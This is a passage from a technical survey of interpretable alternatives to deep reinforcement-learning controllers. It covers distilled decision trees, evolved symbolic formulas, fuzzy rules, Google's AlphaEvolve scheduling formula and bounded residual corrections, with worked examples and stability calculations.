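In data networks, *Interpreting Deep Learning-Based Networking Systems* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2019) introduces Metis, which distils neural policies into decision trees with a method like VIPER and then prunes them. The paper's main example is Pensieve, a neural network that chooses the quality of an online video. The video arrives in four-second pieces, each available at six bitrates from 300 to 4,300 kilobits per second. High bitrates look better, but if the connection slows down, the player runs out of stored video and stops.

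The tree could have up to 1,000 leaves before pruning. After it was pruned to 200, its average score for viewing quality was within 0.6 percent of Pensieve's on recorded mobile and broadband connections. It therefore kept nearly all of Pensieve's gain of about 14 percent over earlier methods. Two hundred leaves are still a lot to read, and Meng and colleagues print only the top four levels. These showed that Pensieve depended heavily on the bitrate of the previous piece of video. The researchers then redesigned the neural network to give this input a more direct path to the output, which improved its score by 5.1 percent on average.

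Meng and colleagues also used the tree to repair a fault it had copied from Pensieve, which rarely chose two of the middle bitrates. On a steady connection of 3,000 kilobits per second, the best choice is 2,850, but Pensieve picked it 0.4 percent of the time and kept jumping between 1,850 and 4,300. Several simple hand-written methods got this right. After extra examples of the neglected bitrates were added to its training data, the new tree scored about 1 percent higher than the network on average. They had found the fault by counting Pensieve's choices, which doesn't require a tree. The tree made the repair faster, because refitting it takes less than a minute, compared with hours or days for retraining the network.

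AuTO, a neural system that schedules data flows between servers, takes 62 milliseconds to make a decision. Short flows finish before then, so it can only manage long flows individually. A decision tree doing the same job lost at most 2 percent of performance and made decisions about 27 times faster. This let it manage 33 percent more flows on one set of traffic data. With the wider coverage, average completion times were 1.5 and 4.4 percent shorter than the neural network's on two data sets.

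Metis replaces only some neural networks with decision trees. For a system that plans routes across a whole data network, it highlights the links that matter most to each route and leaves the neural planner in control. Meng and colleagues also point out that a decision tree cannot faithfully copy a neural network with internal memory.

*Symbolic distillation* turns the policy into formulas. *Symbolic Distillation for Learned TCP Congestion Control* (2022) applies it to the rule that decides how fast a computer sends data, which has to run constantly and with very little delay. The researchers train an RL agent, divide network conditions into contexts, and fit a formula to the agent's behaviour in each. A lightweight classifier selects which formula to use. The researchers claim that the distilled controller outperforms the best RL methods and runs as fast as classical ones. The controller's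 readability depends on the classifier as well as the formulas, because an engineer needs to know why a particular formula is active.

Researchers have also built interpretable versions of cluster schedulers, which decide when and where computing jobs run. *Interpretable Modeling of Deep Reinforcement Learning Driven Scheduling* (2024) distils a neural scheduler into a tree and uses the tree to help design the reward. *Learning Interpretable Scheduling Algorithms for Data Processing Clusters* (2024) trains readable models on an RL scheduler's decisions, and warns that such schedulers are still far from practical deployment.

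### Google's scheduling formula

Google has deployed a readable scheduling rule, but did not distil it from a neural policy. Its data centres use a program called Borg to assign jobs to machines. A machine that runs out of memory can take no more jobs, even if half its processors are idle, and the idle processors are then "stranded". Borg already had a formula for ranking machines. Google improved it with AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models repeatedly rewrite a program and keep the versions that score well. As the white paper *AlphaEvolve* gives it, the new formula is

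$$\text{score} = -\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right)$$

where $c$ is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and $m$ is the share of its free memory. The job goes to the machine with the highest score, subject to Borg's other objectives.

Suppose a job needs 4 processor cores and 16 gigabytes of memory. On a machine with 8 cores and 32 gigabytes free, both shares are 0.5 and the score is −3. On a machine with 5 cores and 80 gigabytes free, the shares are 0.8 and 0.2 and the score is −5.25. The second machine would be left with one core and 64 gigabytes, which few later jobs could use. A much emptier machine, where both shares are 0.1, scores −2.2, so the formula also favours machines with more free space. Anyone can calculate these scores with a pocket calculator, so the formula easily passes Lipton's test of simulatability.

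Google evolved the formula in a simulator built on past workloads, tested it on more recent ones, and then introduced it across all its data centres. Measurements after the rollout showed that the formula recovers an average of 0.7 percent of the company's computing resources that would otherwise be stranded. Google DeepMind (2025) reported in May 2025 that the formula had been in production for over a year. It only ranks machines that Borg has already found able to run the job, so a bad score can waste capacity but cannot send a job to a machine without room for it.

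Google has ample expertise in neural networks and considered deep RL for this critical system, but chose the four-term arithmetic formula. According to the white paper, it did so because the formula performed better and was easier for engineers to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. All the figures come from Google, and the paper gives no results for RL, so outsiders cannot tell how much better the formula was or how hard Google tried to make RL work.

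### Which tasks lose little performance?

Of these controllers, only Google's formula has evidence from a working system, and it replaced another formula, not a neural network. Meng and colleagues used recorded connections and a testbed of 16 servers, and the grid and traffic controllers ran in simulators. There seems to be no solid test of a readable substitute for a neural controller in water supply or wastewater treatment.

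The studies are too few, and their measures too different, to settle which tasks suit readable controllers, but they cast doubt on some obvious guesses. A small tree or formula has an advantage when decisions must be made faster than the neural network can make them, as with AuTO, but the need for speed does not make the neural network's behaviour easier to copy.

A short list of actions does not guarantee success. The keep-or-switch signal formulas had only two actions and still lost 18 percent. The grid controller had 219, but a small tree was enough because the teacher relied mainly on two of them. How long a mistake lasts may matter more. A poorly placed computing job wastes some capacity on one machine, whereas a badly timed signal change also alters the choices available at the next step. In the simulated factory, where distilled trees failed, the effects of an error could persist in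 the storage tanks for hours.

A good simulator has the clearest benefit, because researchers can use it to judge candidates by how well they control the system. In a test by Xie and colleagues, travel times averaged 14 percent longer than the teacher's when the search rewarded only agreement with the teacher, and 13 percent shorter when it rewarded only performance. Google also ran its candidate formulas in a simulator. The factory researchers had a simulator too, but fitted their trees only to the network's recorded decisions.

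## Can a controller be a short equation?

Google's scheduling formula came from a search that scored each candidate by its performance. Hein and colleagues at Siemens compared this approach with fitting formulas to a neural network's actions. They used genetic programming for both, which improves a population of formulas over many generations by selecting, recombining and altering them.

### Breeding formulas

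The program stores each formula as a tree. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a formula sets the speed of a cooling-tower fan in percent from the outdoor temperature $T$ in °C:

$$8 \times (T - 18)$$

Multiplication is at the top of the tree, with the constant 8 on one branch and a subtraction on the other. The subtraction has its own branches for $T$ and 18. A second formula, $40 + 0.5 \times L$, uses the cooling load $L$ in percent.

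Crossover cuts a branch from each tree and swaps them. If the program swaps the 18 in the first formula with the $0.5 \times L$ in the second, the results are

$$8 \times (T - 0.5 \times L) \qquad\text{and}\qquad 40 + 18$$

The first new formula slows the fan as the load rises, so it will score badly and probably be discarded. The second runs the fan at a constant speed, so the program can simplify it to 58. Many crossovers produce useless formulas like these, but the program keeps the occasional good one and reuses its parts in later formulas.

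Hein and colleagues start with random formulas and give each a fitness score. To pick a parent, the program draws three formulas at random and takes the best. Crossover produces 45 percent of the next generation, and another 5 percent are unchanged copies of good formulas. Simplified formulas make up 10 percent, and 30 percent are new random formulas.

The last 10 percent come from mutation, which, unlike crossover, changes a formula's constants but not its structure. The program redraws each constant from a bell curve centred on its old value, with a standard deviation of 10 percent, so the 8 might become 7.5 or 8.9. The program keeps the altered formula only if it scores better than the original.

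### Charging for complexity

Since the goal is a readable formula, the program also gives each formula a complexity score, which is the sum of the scores of its parts.

| Part of the formula | Cost |
|---|---:|
| Sensor reading or constant | 1 |
| Plus, minus or times | 1 |
| Division | 2 |
| Logical "and" or "or" | 4 |
| tanh or absolute value | 4 |
| "If" | 5 |

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1. The complexity weights come from Eureqa, a commercial program for symbolic regression. The fan formula $8 \times (T-18)$ has three operands and two operations, so its complexity is 5. The rule "if $L > 60$ then 80, else 40" has a complexity of 13, with a comparison weighted at 4, as in Hein's doctoral thesis, *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Policies by Evolutionary Computation* (2019).

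These complexity weights favour smooth formulas over thresholds. An operator who finds IF-THEN rules easier to read than products might prefer different weights, and Hein and colleagues intend plant experts to set their own. The program returns the best formula it has found at each level of complexity, so an engineer can see how much each additional term improves performance.

### Direct search against imitation

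The experiments used three simulated tasks. For each one, the researchers recorded how the system responded to various actions and trained neural networks on these records to predict the system's next state. They then trained a neural policy on this learned model, evolved formulas that earned a high return on it, and evolved other formulas to reproduce the neural policy's actions. Finally, they tested the policies on each task's true equations.

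In the mountain car task, a weak car has to rock back and forth in a valley to build up enough speed to climb out. Each time step before it reaches the top adds to a penalty, and later steps add less. The neural policy had a penalty of 41.0 and would have a complexity of 1,581 if written as a formula. Evolved formulas with a complexity of 5 or more had a median penalty of 41.8. If each controller took the same number of steps on every climb, the neural policy would take about 63 steps and a formula with the median penalty about 65.

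Even a formula with a complexity of 1 got the car to the top. It sets the force equal to the car's velocity, so the force always pushes the car in the direction it is already moving. Imitation also worked well here, and its formulas did only slightly worse than those from direct search.

The two methods differed more clearly when balancing a pole on a cart. The table gives penalties on the learned model (lower is better) and the complexity at which directly evolved formulas began to beat the network on the true equations.

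| Task | Network's complexity | Network's penalty | Evolved formulas' median penalty | Formulas beat network on true equations |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| Mountain car | 1,581 | 41.0 | 41.8 from complexity 5 | – |
| Cart-pole | 2,471 | 27.1 | 27.5 or less from complexity 13 | From complexity 11 |
| Industrial benchmark | 43,617 | 165.5 | Higher than the network's | From complexity 11 |

On the cart-pole, ten separate runs of direct search found similar formulas, which used the same readings with nearly the same ratios between the coefficients. The formulas often differed only by a constant factor. A weighted sum of all four readings, with one weight fixed at 1, has a complexity of exactly 13, so the good formulas may have been close to ordinary linear laws.

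The networks in these experiments were larger than necessary. In Hein's thesis, a smaller network of complexity 321 had a mountain-car penalty of 41.5, while formulas of complexity 5 or more had a median penalty of 41.6 or lower. On the cart-pole, a network of complexity 481 had a penalty of 1.8 on the learned model, and formulas of complexity 11 or more had a median of 2.1 or lower. The formulas are still far shorter than the networks, but by a smaller factor than in the original figures.

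The two sets of cart-pole penalties are not comparable. Under the reward printed in the original paper, a controller that never drops the pole can have a penalty of at most about 3.2. The thesis figures fit that reward, but the original paper reports a penalty of 27.1 for a successful network, so it probably used another scale.

### The industrial benchmark

Siemens researchers designed the industrial benchmark to be about as difficult as controlling a real wind or gas turbine, without modelling any particular machine. The controller adjusts three variables called velocity, gain and shift. An outside setpoint, which stands for something like the load on a power station, affects the results but is beyond the controller's influence. The reward at each step is

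$$r = -c - 3f$$

where $c$ is the consumption of resources such as fuel, and $f$ is fatigue, or wear. Reducing one tends to increase the other. The effects of an action are delayed and partly random, and some of the system's state is hidden. To make up for this, the policy can use the last 30 values of all six measurements, or 180 inputs.

Separate runs again found similar formulas. For the change in shift, those with a total complexity of 21 to 29 for all three actions had the form

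$$\Delta h_t = \alpha\,h_{t-k} + \beta\,p, \qquad k \in \{2,3,4\}$$

where $h_{t-k}$ is the shift two to four steps earlier, $p$ is the setpoint, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that differ between runs. The formula uses rescaled values, which measure how many standard deviations a reading is from its average. The benchmark limits the result to between −1 and 1, then moves the shift by 5.75 times that amount.

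Suppose, using invented values, that $k=3$, $\alpha=-0.8$ and $\beta=0.4$. If the setpoint is 84, one standard deviation above its average of 55, and the shift was at its average of 49 three steps ago, then $\Delta h_t$ is 0.4 and the shift rises by 2.3. The shift keeps rising, goes slightly past 64 because the formula responds to the reading from three steps earlier, and then comes back to settle at about 64. An engineer can work out this resting position for any setpoint.

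On the learned model, the neural policy had a lower penalty than the median formula, although one of the ten runs produced a formula slightly better than the policy. On the true equations, formulas with a complexity of 11 or more beat the neural policy. A complexity of 11 is fewer than four symbols for each of the three actions. Formulas learned by imitation did not control the benchmark well.

### Why imitation did worse

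Imitation failed even though its populations were ten times as large as those for direct search, with up to 10,000 candidate formulas per generation.

As with trees, a formula that copies the network more closely can be a worse controller. Suppose a network always pushes the mountain car with full force, 1 or −1. One formula always pushes in the right direction, but with a force of only 0.3, so its squared error is 0.49 at every step. Another matches the network exactly 90 percent of the time and pushes with full force in the wrong direction otherwise, so its average squared error is 0.40. The second formula therefore scores better as an imitation, even if its mistakes occur just when the car needs a push to leave the valley.

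The training data also came only from the network's own runs, as with the factory trees. In the industrial benchmark, the researchers evolved a separate formula for each of the three actions, choosing each by its fitting error, and then combined them. But performance depends on how the three actions work together. A small velocity error that is harmless with the network's gain might worsen control with the formula's gain. Direct search instead scores all three formulas together as one controller.

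A network can also produce actions that no short formula can reproduce. *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning Without Oracles* (Qiu and Zhu, 2022) cites the difference between the policies that networks and short programs can represent as a reason to search for programs without a neural teacher. On the cart-pole, the results of the ten imitation runs varied widely, which Hein and colleagues take as a sign that the network's actions changed in a highly non-linear way.

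These experiments used plain imitation, and DAgger or VIPER might have narrowed the gap.

### How a short formula limits the damage from model errors

The networks outperformed the median formulas on the learned model but did worse than them on the true equations of the cart-pole and the industrial benchmark. Hein and colleagues conclude that the networks had exploited errors in the learned model.

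For example, a learned model might wrongly predict that running the fan at full speed uses almost no power when the outdoor temperature is between 31 and 32°C. A network with thousands of weights can lower its predicted energy use by learning to run the fan at full speed in just that range. The formula $8 \times (T-18)$ has only two constants, and changing either one to exploit the error also changes the fan speed at other temperatures, which usually worsens the formula's score by more than the error improves it. The network therefore scores better on the learned model, even though the formula may control the real plant better.

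A formula gives no protection if the model is wrong in the same direction everywhere. If the model underestimates fan power at all temperatures, the search will choose constants that run the fan too fast, and the formula will waste energy just as the network would.

The results also don't show that formulas are the only remedy, because each task had only one neural policy. A smaller network, or one trained on several different models at once, might have exploited fewer model errors. If an engineer has only one learned model, testing the final policy on a separate model can reveal whether part of its predicted performance comes from errors in the first.

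### Fuzzy rules

Engineers have for decades used another type of readable controller, based on fuzzy rules. A fuzzy rule can apply to some degree, rather than only fully or not at all. One rule might speed up a fan when the water is "around 30°C", and another might slow it down at "around 22°C". At 28°C both rules apply, the first more strongly.

In *Generating Interpretable Fuzzy Controllers using Particle Swarm Optimization and Genetic Programming* (Hein, Udluft and Runkler, 2018), the action is a weighted average of the rules' outputs:

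$$\pi(s) = \tanh\left(\alpha\,\frac{\sum_i m_i(s)\,o_i}{\sum_i m_i(s)}\right), \qquad m_i(s)=\prod_j \exp\left(-\frac{(s_j-c_{ij})^2}{2\sigma_{ij}^2}\right)$$

Here $o_i$ is the output of rule $i$, and $m_i$ is its weight, or how strongly the rule applies. The weight is highest when each reading $s_j$ equals the rule's centre $c_{ij}$, and the width $\sigma_{ij}$ sets how quickly it falls as the reading moves away from the centre. The constant $\alpha$ sets how sharply the action responds. If the two fan rules have outputs of 1 and −1 and each has a width of 4°C, their weights at 28°C are about 0.88 and 0.32. The weighted average is 0.46, and with $\alpha=1$ the action is 0.43, a moderate increase in speed.

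The study compared two ways of finding the rules. In the first, an engineer fixes the number of rules and the readings they use, and particle swarm optimisation tunes the constants. In the second, genetic programming chooses the rules and readings as well as the constants. Both methods score candidate rules on a learned model, as in the formula experiments.

On the industrial benchmark, the swarm method needed a complexity of at least 129 to reach a score of −5,700. Genetic programming reached −5,635, about 1 percent better, at a complexity of 94. Complexity is measured differently here than for formulas. Each rule adds 11, including its output, each condition adds 5, and each action adds 1. The swarm's controller therefore has six rules with 12 conditions in total, while a complexity of 94 works out to six rules with five conditions, which gives an engineer far less to read.

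The ranking of the two methods reversed on a harder version of the cart-pole, where the pole can start hanging down and the cart has to swing it up. All four readings matter in this task, so genetic programming gained little from being able to select among them. On the learned model, the swarm's median penalty at a complexity of 63 was 47.05, while the best result from genetic programming at that complexity or lower was 48.88. But on the true equations, some of the evolved controllers beat the swarm's. Hein and colleagues suggest that the swarm had fitted its constants too closely to the model, so even a readable controller can exploit model errors.

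Fuzzy rules are easy to understand one at a time but harder to understand together. Each rule's weight follows a bell curve, which never reaches zero, so every rule affects every action at least slightly. An operator can draw the combined result of two rules on a graph, but with twenty overlapping rules they would have to calculate twenty weights to find out why the fan sped up.

### Other ways to find a formula

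Genetic programming changes formulas at random. *Discovering symbolic policies with deep reinforcement learning* (2021) instead trains a neural network to write them one symbol at a time. The training concentrates on the best formulas in each batch, because one excellent formula is more useful than a batch that is good on average. The finished formula then controls the plant without the neural network.

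Tasks with several actions are harder, because a good formula for one action can look bad while the formulas for the others are still poor. The method therefore starts with a trained neural policy and replaces it with formulas one action at a time. For a chiller plant, it might find a formula for the water temperature while the network still controls the pumps, and then find one for the pumps.

Across eight benchmark tasks, the resulting formulas had a better average rank and a higher average score than seven deep RL algorithms. Formulas can therefore compete with networks on such tasks, though a formula won't necessarily do better on any given one.

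Sometimes a person can write the formula after studying a network. *Discovering Interpretable Multi-Parameter Control Policies for Evolutionary Algorithms Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies a controller that adjusts an optimisation program's settings while it runs. The researchers trained networks with deep RL, examined which settings mattered most and how the networks chose them, and wrote a formula by hand. An automatic tuner then improved the formula's constants.

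The learned networks depended on the particular problem, whereas the formula worked across problem sizes. Both the handwritten and tuned versions of the formula consistently outperformed all existing baselines, on problems as large as $n = 40{,}000$. This is a promising use for a network that nobody intends to deploy. But the task is purely computational, so the researchers could test the formula repeatedly without risking equipment.

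*BASIL* (2025) also evolves compact symbolic policies and suggests that symbolic learning may be a necessary path for RL. The experiments above support only the narrower claim that short formulas work well on tasks with a few informative readings and a model good enough to score candidate formulas.

### Inputs, delays and search cost

The number of possible formulas grows quickly with the number of inputs. Even if each of the three industrial-benchmark actions used just two of the 180 inputs, there would be 16,110 possible pairs for each action and about 4 trillion combinations for all three, before choosing any constants. Genetic programming tries only a tiny fraction of these, so it can't rule out a better formula of the same length.

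Most of the computation goes into scoring candidate controllers. The main search for fuzzy rules scored 10 million of them. On the industrial benchmark, each score required predicting 100 steps from each of 100 starting states, so the whole search required 100 billion predicted steps. This is feasible on a fast learned model, where many candidates can run in parallel. On a real plant with one step per second, it would take about 3,200 years. A slow, detailed building simulator could also make the search impractical.

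An engineer can first reduce the number of inputs. Hein and colleagues had an optimiser plan good actions on the learned model, then ranked the inputs by how much information they gave about those actions. For the change in shift, the most informative input was the shift four steps earlier, followed by the setpoint. This agrees with the formulas from the other study. However, the ranking can discard an input that is useful only in combination with another.

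A formula that takes past readings as inputs has a limited memory. In the industrial benchmark, the formula cannot respond to events more than 30 steps ago, and a longer window would add more inputs to the search. A PID controller instead keeps a running total of its error, which stores the effect of the whole past in one number. Genetic programming can also evolve equations that update such stored values. An operator then has to understand how the stored value changes as well as how it affects the action.

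### When a short formula is hard to understand

A complexity score counts symbols, regardless of what they mean. The fan formula $8 \times (T-18)$ has a complexity of 5, and an operator can see that the fan starts at 18°C and speeds up as the weather gets warmer. An invented formula for the industrial benchmark,

$$v_{t-7} \times (f_{t-1} - c_{t-13})$$

has the same complexity. It multiplies an old velocity by the difference between recent fatigue and even older consumption. The formula is simulatable, but few people could say why it should control a turbine well.

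It is similarly unclear why the real formulas for the shift use a value from two to four steps earlier, when the current shift was also among the inputs. The overshoot this causes may be useful in a system with delays, or the old reading may stand in for a hidden variable. An engineer cannot tell which from the formula alone and would have to replace the old value with the current one and test the result. This is easy in a short formula because the engineer can change one term without changing the rest.

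Hein and colleagues recommend comparing formulas from several runs. If the formulas from ten runs use the same readings in the same way, the pattern is less likely to be an accident of the search. But all ten runs use the same learned model, so an error in that model could also produce the shared pattern.

### Use in real plants

*Trustworthy AI for Process Automation on a Chylla-Haase Polymerization Reactor* (Hein and Labisch, 2021) comes closest of these studies to a specific industrial process. The reactor is a stirred tank with a cooling jacket, a common design for making pigments, polymers and medical products. Hein and Labisch applied genetic programming to existing reactor data to produce a set of simple formulas from which an expert could choose. They report that a low-complexity formula kept the temperature close to its target. They tested it on the original reactor template, which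 appears to be a simulation rather than a working reactor.

The Siemens experiments therefore show that the method can handle realistic difficulties, but they do not show that an evolved formula has run a turbine or a chemical plant. Google's scheduling formula remains the clearest case of long-term use, but it assigns computing jobs rather than controlling physical equipment.

Existing plant data may also be less useful than the benchmark data. For the simulated tasks, the researchers could apply random actions and see how the system responded. A turbine's records mostly contain the few actions its current controller takes, which is the problem that spoiled the early models in the cooling trials. Researchers could not use a model built from such records to distinguish good formulas from bad ones, so the owner would first have to allow some carefully limited experiments on the plant.

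## Can a limit on a learned correction contain its opacity?

Unlike an evolved formula, which replaces the existing controller, a residual policy leaves that controller running and adds a learned correction, which a program clips to between $-b$ and $b$. The network that computes the correction is still opaque, but the operator may not need to understand it if the limit $b$ keeps the correction from ever doing much harm.

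### From heating coils to robots

The name "residual reinforcement learning" comes from robotics, where Silver and colleagues and Johannink and colleagues both published versions of the idea in 2018. *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control*, by Johannink and colleagues, divides the reward into two parts. One depends on the robot's own position, which conventional feedback controls well. The other can depend on the objects the robot touches, where friction and contact are hard to model, so RL learns that part. The robot receives the sum of the feedback controller's command and the learned command.

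Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inverter-based Volt-Var Control*, cite earlier robotics work that gave the learned correction twice the range of the original actions. A correction that large can completely override the classical controller.

The arrangement is older than its name, and some of the early work dealt with heating. *Robust Learning Control with Application to HVAC Systems*, a set of slides by Anderson, Hittle and Young from Colorado State University, describes an experimental air-heating rig on which a small neural network added its output to that of a PI controller. The network had learned from steady-state data which command would hold a given temperature, and the PI controller removed the remaining error. The combination performed better than the PI controller alone. The same group also ran an RL agent in parallel with a controller.

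### How far a bounded correction can move a plant

A limit on the correction is a limit on a command, whereas the operator cares about temperatures or voltages. To get from one to the other, the engineer needs a model of the plant. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chemical reactor follows

$$x_{k+1} = 0.9\,x_k + 0.5\,(u_k + r_k), \qquad |r_k| \le 1$$

Here $x$ is the temperature in °C above normal and $r$ is the learned correction. The factor 0.9 already includes the classical controller's feedback, so $u$ is only what that controller adds on a fixed schedule.

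Imagine running the reactor twice from the same starting point, once with the correction and once without. The scheduled commands are the same in both runs and cancel out, so the difference $d$ between the two temperatures follows

$$d_{k+1} = 0.9\,d_k + 0.5\,r_k$$

Each correction adds at most 0.5°C, and 90 percent of the difference survives to the next step. Adding up all the past corrections gives

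$$|d_k| \;\le\; 0.5\,(1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots) \;=\; \frac{0.5}{1-0.9} \;=\; 5$$

So the network can shift the temperature by at most 5°C, whatever it computes, and it gets near that maximum only by correcting in one direction for many steps. Ten steps of full correction shift the temperature by 3.3°C, and twenty steps by 4.4°C. A correction that alternates between 1 and −1 at every step eventually shifts it by only about 0.26°C in either direction.

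The worst-case shift depends heavily on how quickly the plant recovers. If the factor were 0.99 instead of 0.9, the same limit would allow a shift of 50°C. An operator who knows $b$ but not the recovery rate therefore does not know the worst case.

The calculation also assumes that the plant is linear, that it is stable under the classical controller, and that no valve reaches the end of its range. The plant is not linear if, say, a safety switch stops a pump at a certain temperature, because a small shift can then have a large effect. Without stability the sum has no upper limit, since even at a factor of exactly 1, each step can add another half degree forever.

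Saturation is easier to overlook. Suppose the reaction gives off heat, so that without feedback the temperature's deviation from normal would follow $x_{k+1} = 1.05\,x_k$. The feedback opens a cooling valve by 3 percentage points for each degree above normal, which reduces the factor to 0.9, and the worst correction closes the valve by 10 points. At 5°C above normal, the feedback opens the valve by 15 points and the correction closes it by 10, so it has to be 5 points wider open than usual. If the valve is normally 96 percent open, it can open only 4 points further. Even fully open, it can't bring the temperature down from more than 4°C above normal. A sustained correction pushes the temperature past that limit in 16 steps, after which it keeps rising even if the operator switches the correction off.

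### Small steps and several loops

The limit has to apply to the total correction. If the network can change a valve's position by up to 0.1 of its range per step, ten full-size changes in the same direction take the valve from closed to fully open. *Data Informed Residual Reinforcement Learning for High-Dimensional Robotic Tracking Control* (2021) limits the size of each change in the learned part of the command, which protects against sudden jumps. To limit the total as well, the program has to add up the changes and clip the sum.

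Training can set the size of the limit. In *Energy Vision–Language–Action* (2026), a model for managing a home's energy use adds a correction to a rule based on price and stored charge. The correction cannot exceed $|r|$, but $r$ starts at 1 and training adjusts it. The sum of the rule's output and the correction can also leave the normal range of actions, which training penalises but does not rule out. After training, an engineer can look up $r$ to see how large the correction can get, but nobody chose that value for safety.

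Separate limits also say little about several corrections acting together. Take two connected tanks, each of which keeps 80 percent of its own temperature error from one step to the next and picks up 10 percent of its neighbour's:

$$x^{(1)}_{k+1} = 0.8\,x^{(1)}_k + 0.1\,x^{(2)}_k + 0.5\,r^{(1)}_k$$

and likewise for the second tank. If only the first tank has a correction, its temperature can shift by 3.3°C. If both have one and both push the same way, each tank can shift by 5°C. An engineer who tests one loop at a time would miss the extra 1.7°C. The same problem arises wherever controllers share a supply. If each of 50 homes on a cable may raise its heat pump's power by 1 kW, the cable has to carry another 50 kW on the evening when all the networks respond to the same cheap tariff.

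### Deriving the limit from a stability argument

Engineers could pick $b$ by judgement, or they could work out how large a correction the existing controller can tolerate. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2026) did the latter for a six-joint robot arm in *Stability-aware Residual Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robotic Manipulator Disturbance Compensation*. MPC moves the arm, a classical observer estimates disturbing forces such as friction, and a neural network corrects whatever the observer misses.

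Their argument uses the cost that MPC minimises as a measure of how far the arm is from where it should be. At each step the controller lowers this cost by at least $c\,\lVert x\rVert^2$, where $x$ combines the errors in the joints' angles and speeds. A disturbance of size $d$ raises it by at most $\gamma d$. For the cost to keep falling until the error reaches a chosen radius $r_0$, even if the network pushes in the worst direction, the correction must stay below

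$$\rho = \frac{c}{\gamma}\,\max\!\left(\lVert x\rVert^2 - r_0^2,\; 0\right)$$

The arm's controller corrects large errors strongly, which leaves room for a larger learned correction. Close to the target, the limit falls to zero and the network has no effect.

Simulations gave $c = 9.65$ and $\gamma = 2.02$, and the researchers set $r_0$ to 0.05. At a typical error of 0.1, the formula allows about 0.04 newton-metres of torque, whereas the disturbances were on the scale of whole newton-metres. The provably safe correction was therefore too weak to be useful. Kim and colleagues multiplied the limit by 3.5 and capped it at 3 newton-metres. They give a formula for what this costs:

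$$\text{guaranteed radius} = \sqrt{r_0^2 + \frac{3\gamma}{c}}$$

With the researchers' constants, this comes to about 0.79, so the error is guaranteed to stay within a region 16 times as wide as the original target. The guarantee also holds only in a region where the MPC cost has certain properties, and the researchers assumed that such a region exists because calculating it is intractable. The two constants are the 10th and 90th percentiles of simulated values, so some simulated steps were worse than the constants allow.

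Kim and colleagues tested the relaxed limit in simulation by replacing the trained network with a hostile one that always pushed as hard as it could in the same direction as the disturbance. Without the limit, the arm's error grew far larger than it was with no correction. With the relaxed limit, the error still stayed within the guaranteed region. Anyone with a simulator can run this test on a plant without understanding the network. On the real arm, the trained correction reduced the tracking error by 27.8 percent on a circular path and 16.7 percent on a figure of eight, averaged over ten trials each.

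Anderson and colleagues limited the network's weights instead of its output. They calculated a region of weights for which control theory guarantees stability, let the agent learn until its weights reached the edge, and then calculated a new region around that point. On a simulated distillation column that behaved differently from its model, the original controller had a squared error of 0.646. A classical controller designed to tolerate such differences reduced the error to 0.286, and the learning agent reduced it to 0.243. Nearly 90 percent of the improvement came from better classical design. Without the limits, the agent ended up performing just as well, but the plant was unstable at times while the agent learned. Kretchmar (2000), in *A synthesis of reinforcement learning and robust control theory*, explains that a more aggressive controller usually performs better but operates closer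 to instability.

### What a wider limit gains

A tight limit protects the plant but may make the correction too small to help. Liu and colleagues measured this trade-off on simulated power networks. Their controller sets how much reactive power solar inverters and similar devices supply or absorb, in order to keep voltages within an allowed range and reduce losses. Reactive power is a back-and-forth flow of energy that affects the voltage on nearby lines.

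An optimiser supplied the base command, using a network model that overstated the lines' resistance and reactance by 50 percent in the two smaller networks and 30 percent in the largest. An RL agent (SAC) then learned to correct this command by up to $\lambda$ times half of each device's range. For a device that can supply or absorb 2 megavars of reactive power, $\lambda = 0.5$ allows a correction of 1 megavar either way. Liu and colleagues tried ten values of $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 1.

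Each method's score was the gap between its reward and that of an optimiser with a perfect model. The table shows how much smaller this gap was with the correction than with an RL agent that controlled the devices alone.

| Network | Reduction at $\lambda=1$ | Reduction at $\lambda=0.5$ | $\lambda$ with the highest reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 33 nodes | 28% | 44% | about 0.6 |
| 69 nodes | 15% | 50% | about 0.6 |
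| 118 nodes | 55% | 75% | about 0.3 |

(The paper's text has the shortfall falling "to" 44, 50 and 75 percent, but its own breakdown shows that it fell by these amounts.)

A limit tighter than the best one kept the correction from reaching the right action, while a looser one gave the agent more actions to search and made its estimates of their value less accurate. So up to a point, tightening the limit improved both performance and safety. The agent also started with a correction close to zero, so on the first days the network ran about as well as under the optimiser alone.

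Adding a second correction with $\lambda = 0.2$ on top of the first reduced the shortfall by 78 to 81 percent. But the limits add up, so the two corrections together can move a device by up to 0.7 times half its range.

These limits are loose for a safety measure, because Liu and colleagues chose them for performance. The largest network has ten controlled devices, each rated at 2 megavars. At $\lambda = 0.5$ the corrections could be wrong by up to 10 megavars in total, and the clipping does not ensure that voltages stay within limits. But because the devices respond fast and each decision is independent of the last, a wrong action does not carry over to the next step as it would in a plant that stores heat. This is like replacing 0.9 with zero in the reactor equation, which lowers the worst shift from 5 to 0.5.

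For buildings, results at different limits are harder to find. *A Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Building Energy Management* (2019) describes early work in which RL adjusted the output of a PI controller for a heating coil and outperformed the PI controller alone. In *PhysQ* (2022), a learned policy heats a simulated home when electricity is cheap, on top of a backup controller that maintains comfort. The combination cost about 9 percent less than a simple rule that ignored prices. A simple rule with a timer set to heat during the cheap hours might have saved some of that too.

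### Removing the network before the plant runs

*Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) also describes its controller as a hybrid, but the controller contains no learned correction. The study used the industrial benchmark, the Siemens simulation in which a controller adjusts velocity, gain and shift. A PI controller set the velocity to bring the output to a target of 70, and the study examined how to set the gain and shift.

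The researchers trained three types of deep RL agent 50 times each, for 35,000 steps per run. The best agent, trained with TD3, kept its gain action at −1 and its shift action at +1. Gu and colleagues fixed these two values, discarded the agent, and tried 100 pairs of constants for the PI controller. The result scored −203.46, compared with −204.92 for the best TD3 agent and −291.56 for a PI controller with both actions at zero. (Higher is better, and the reward is the researchers' own, so these scores are not comparable with Hein and colleagues'.)

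The controller runs no learned part, so it needs no limit on a learned correction. An engineer can read the whole controller, which consists of two PI constants and two fixed actions. It also avoids the unreliability of the TD3 agents, whose training either solved the task or failed badly. One failed agent drove the output to 100.

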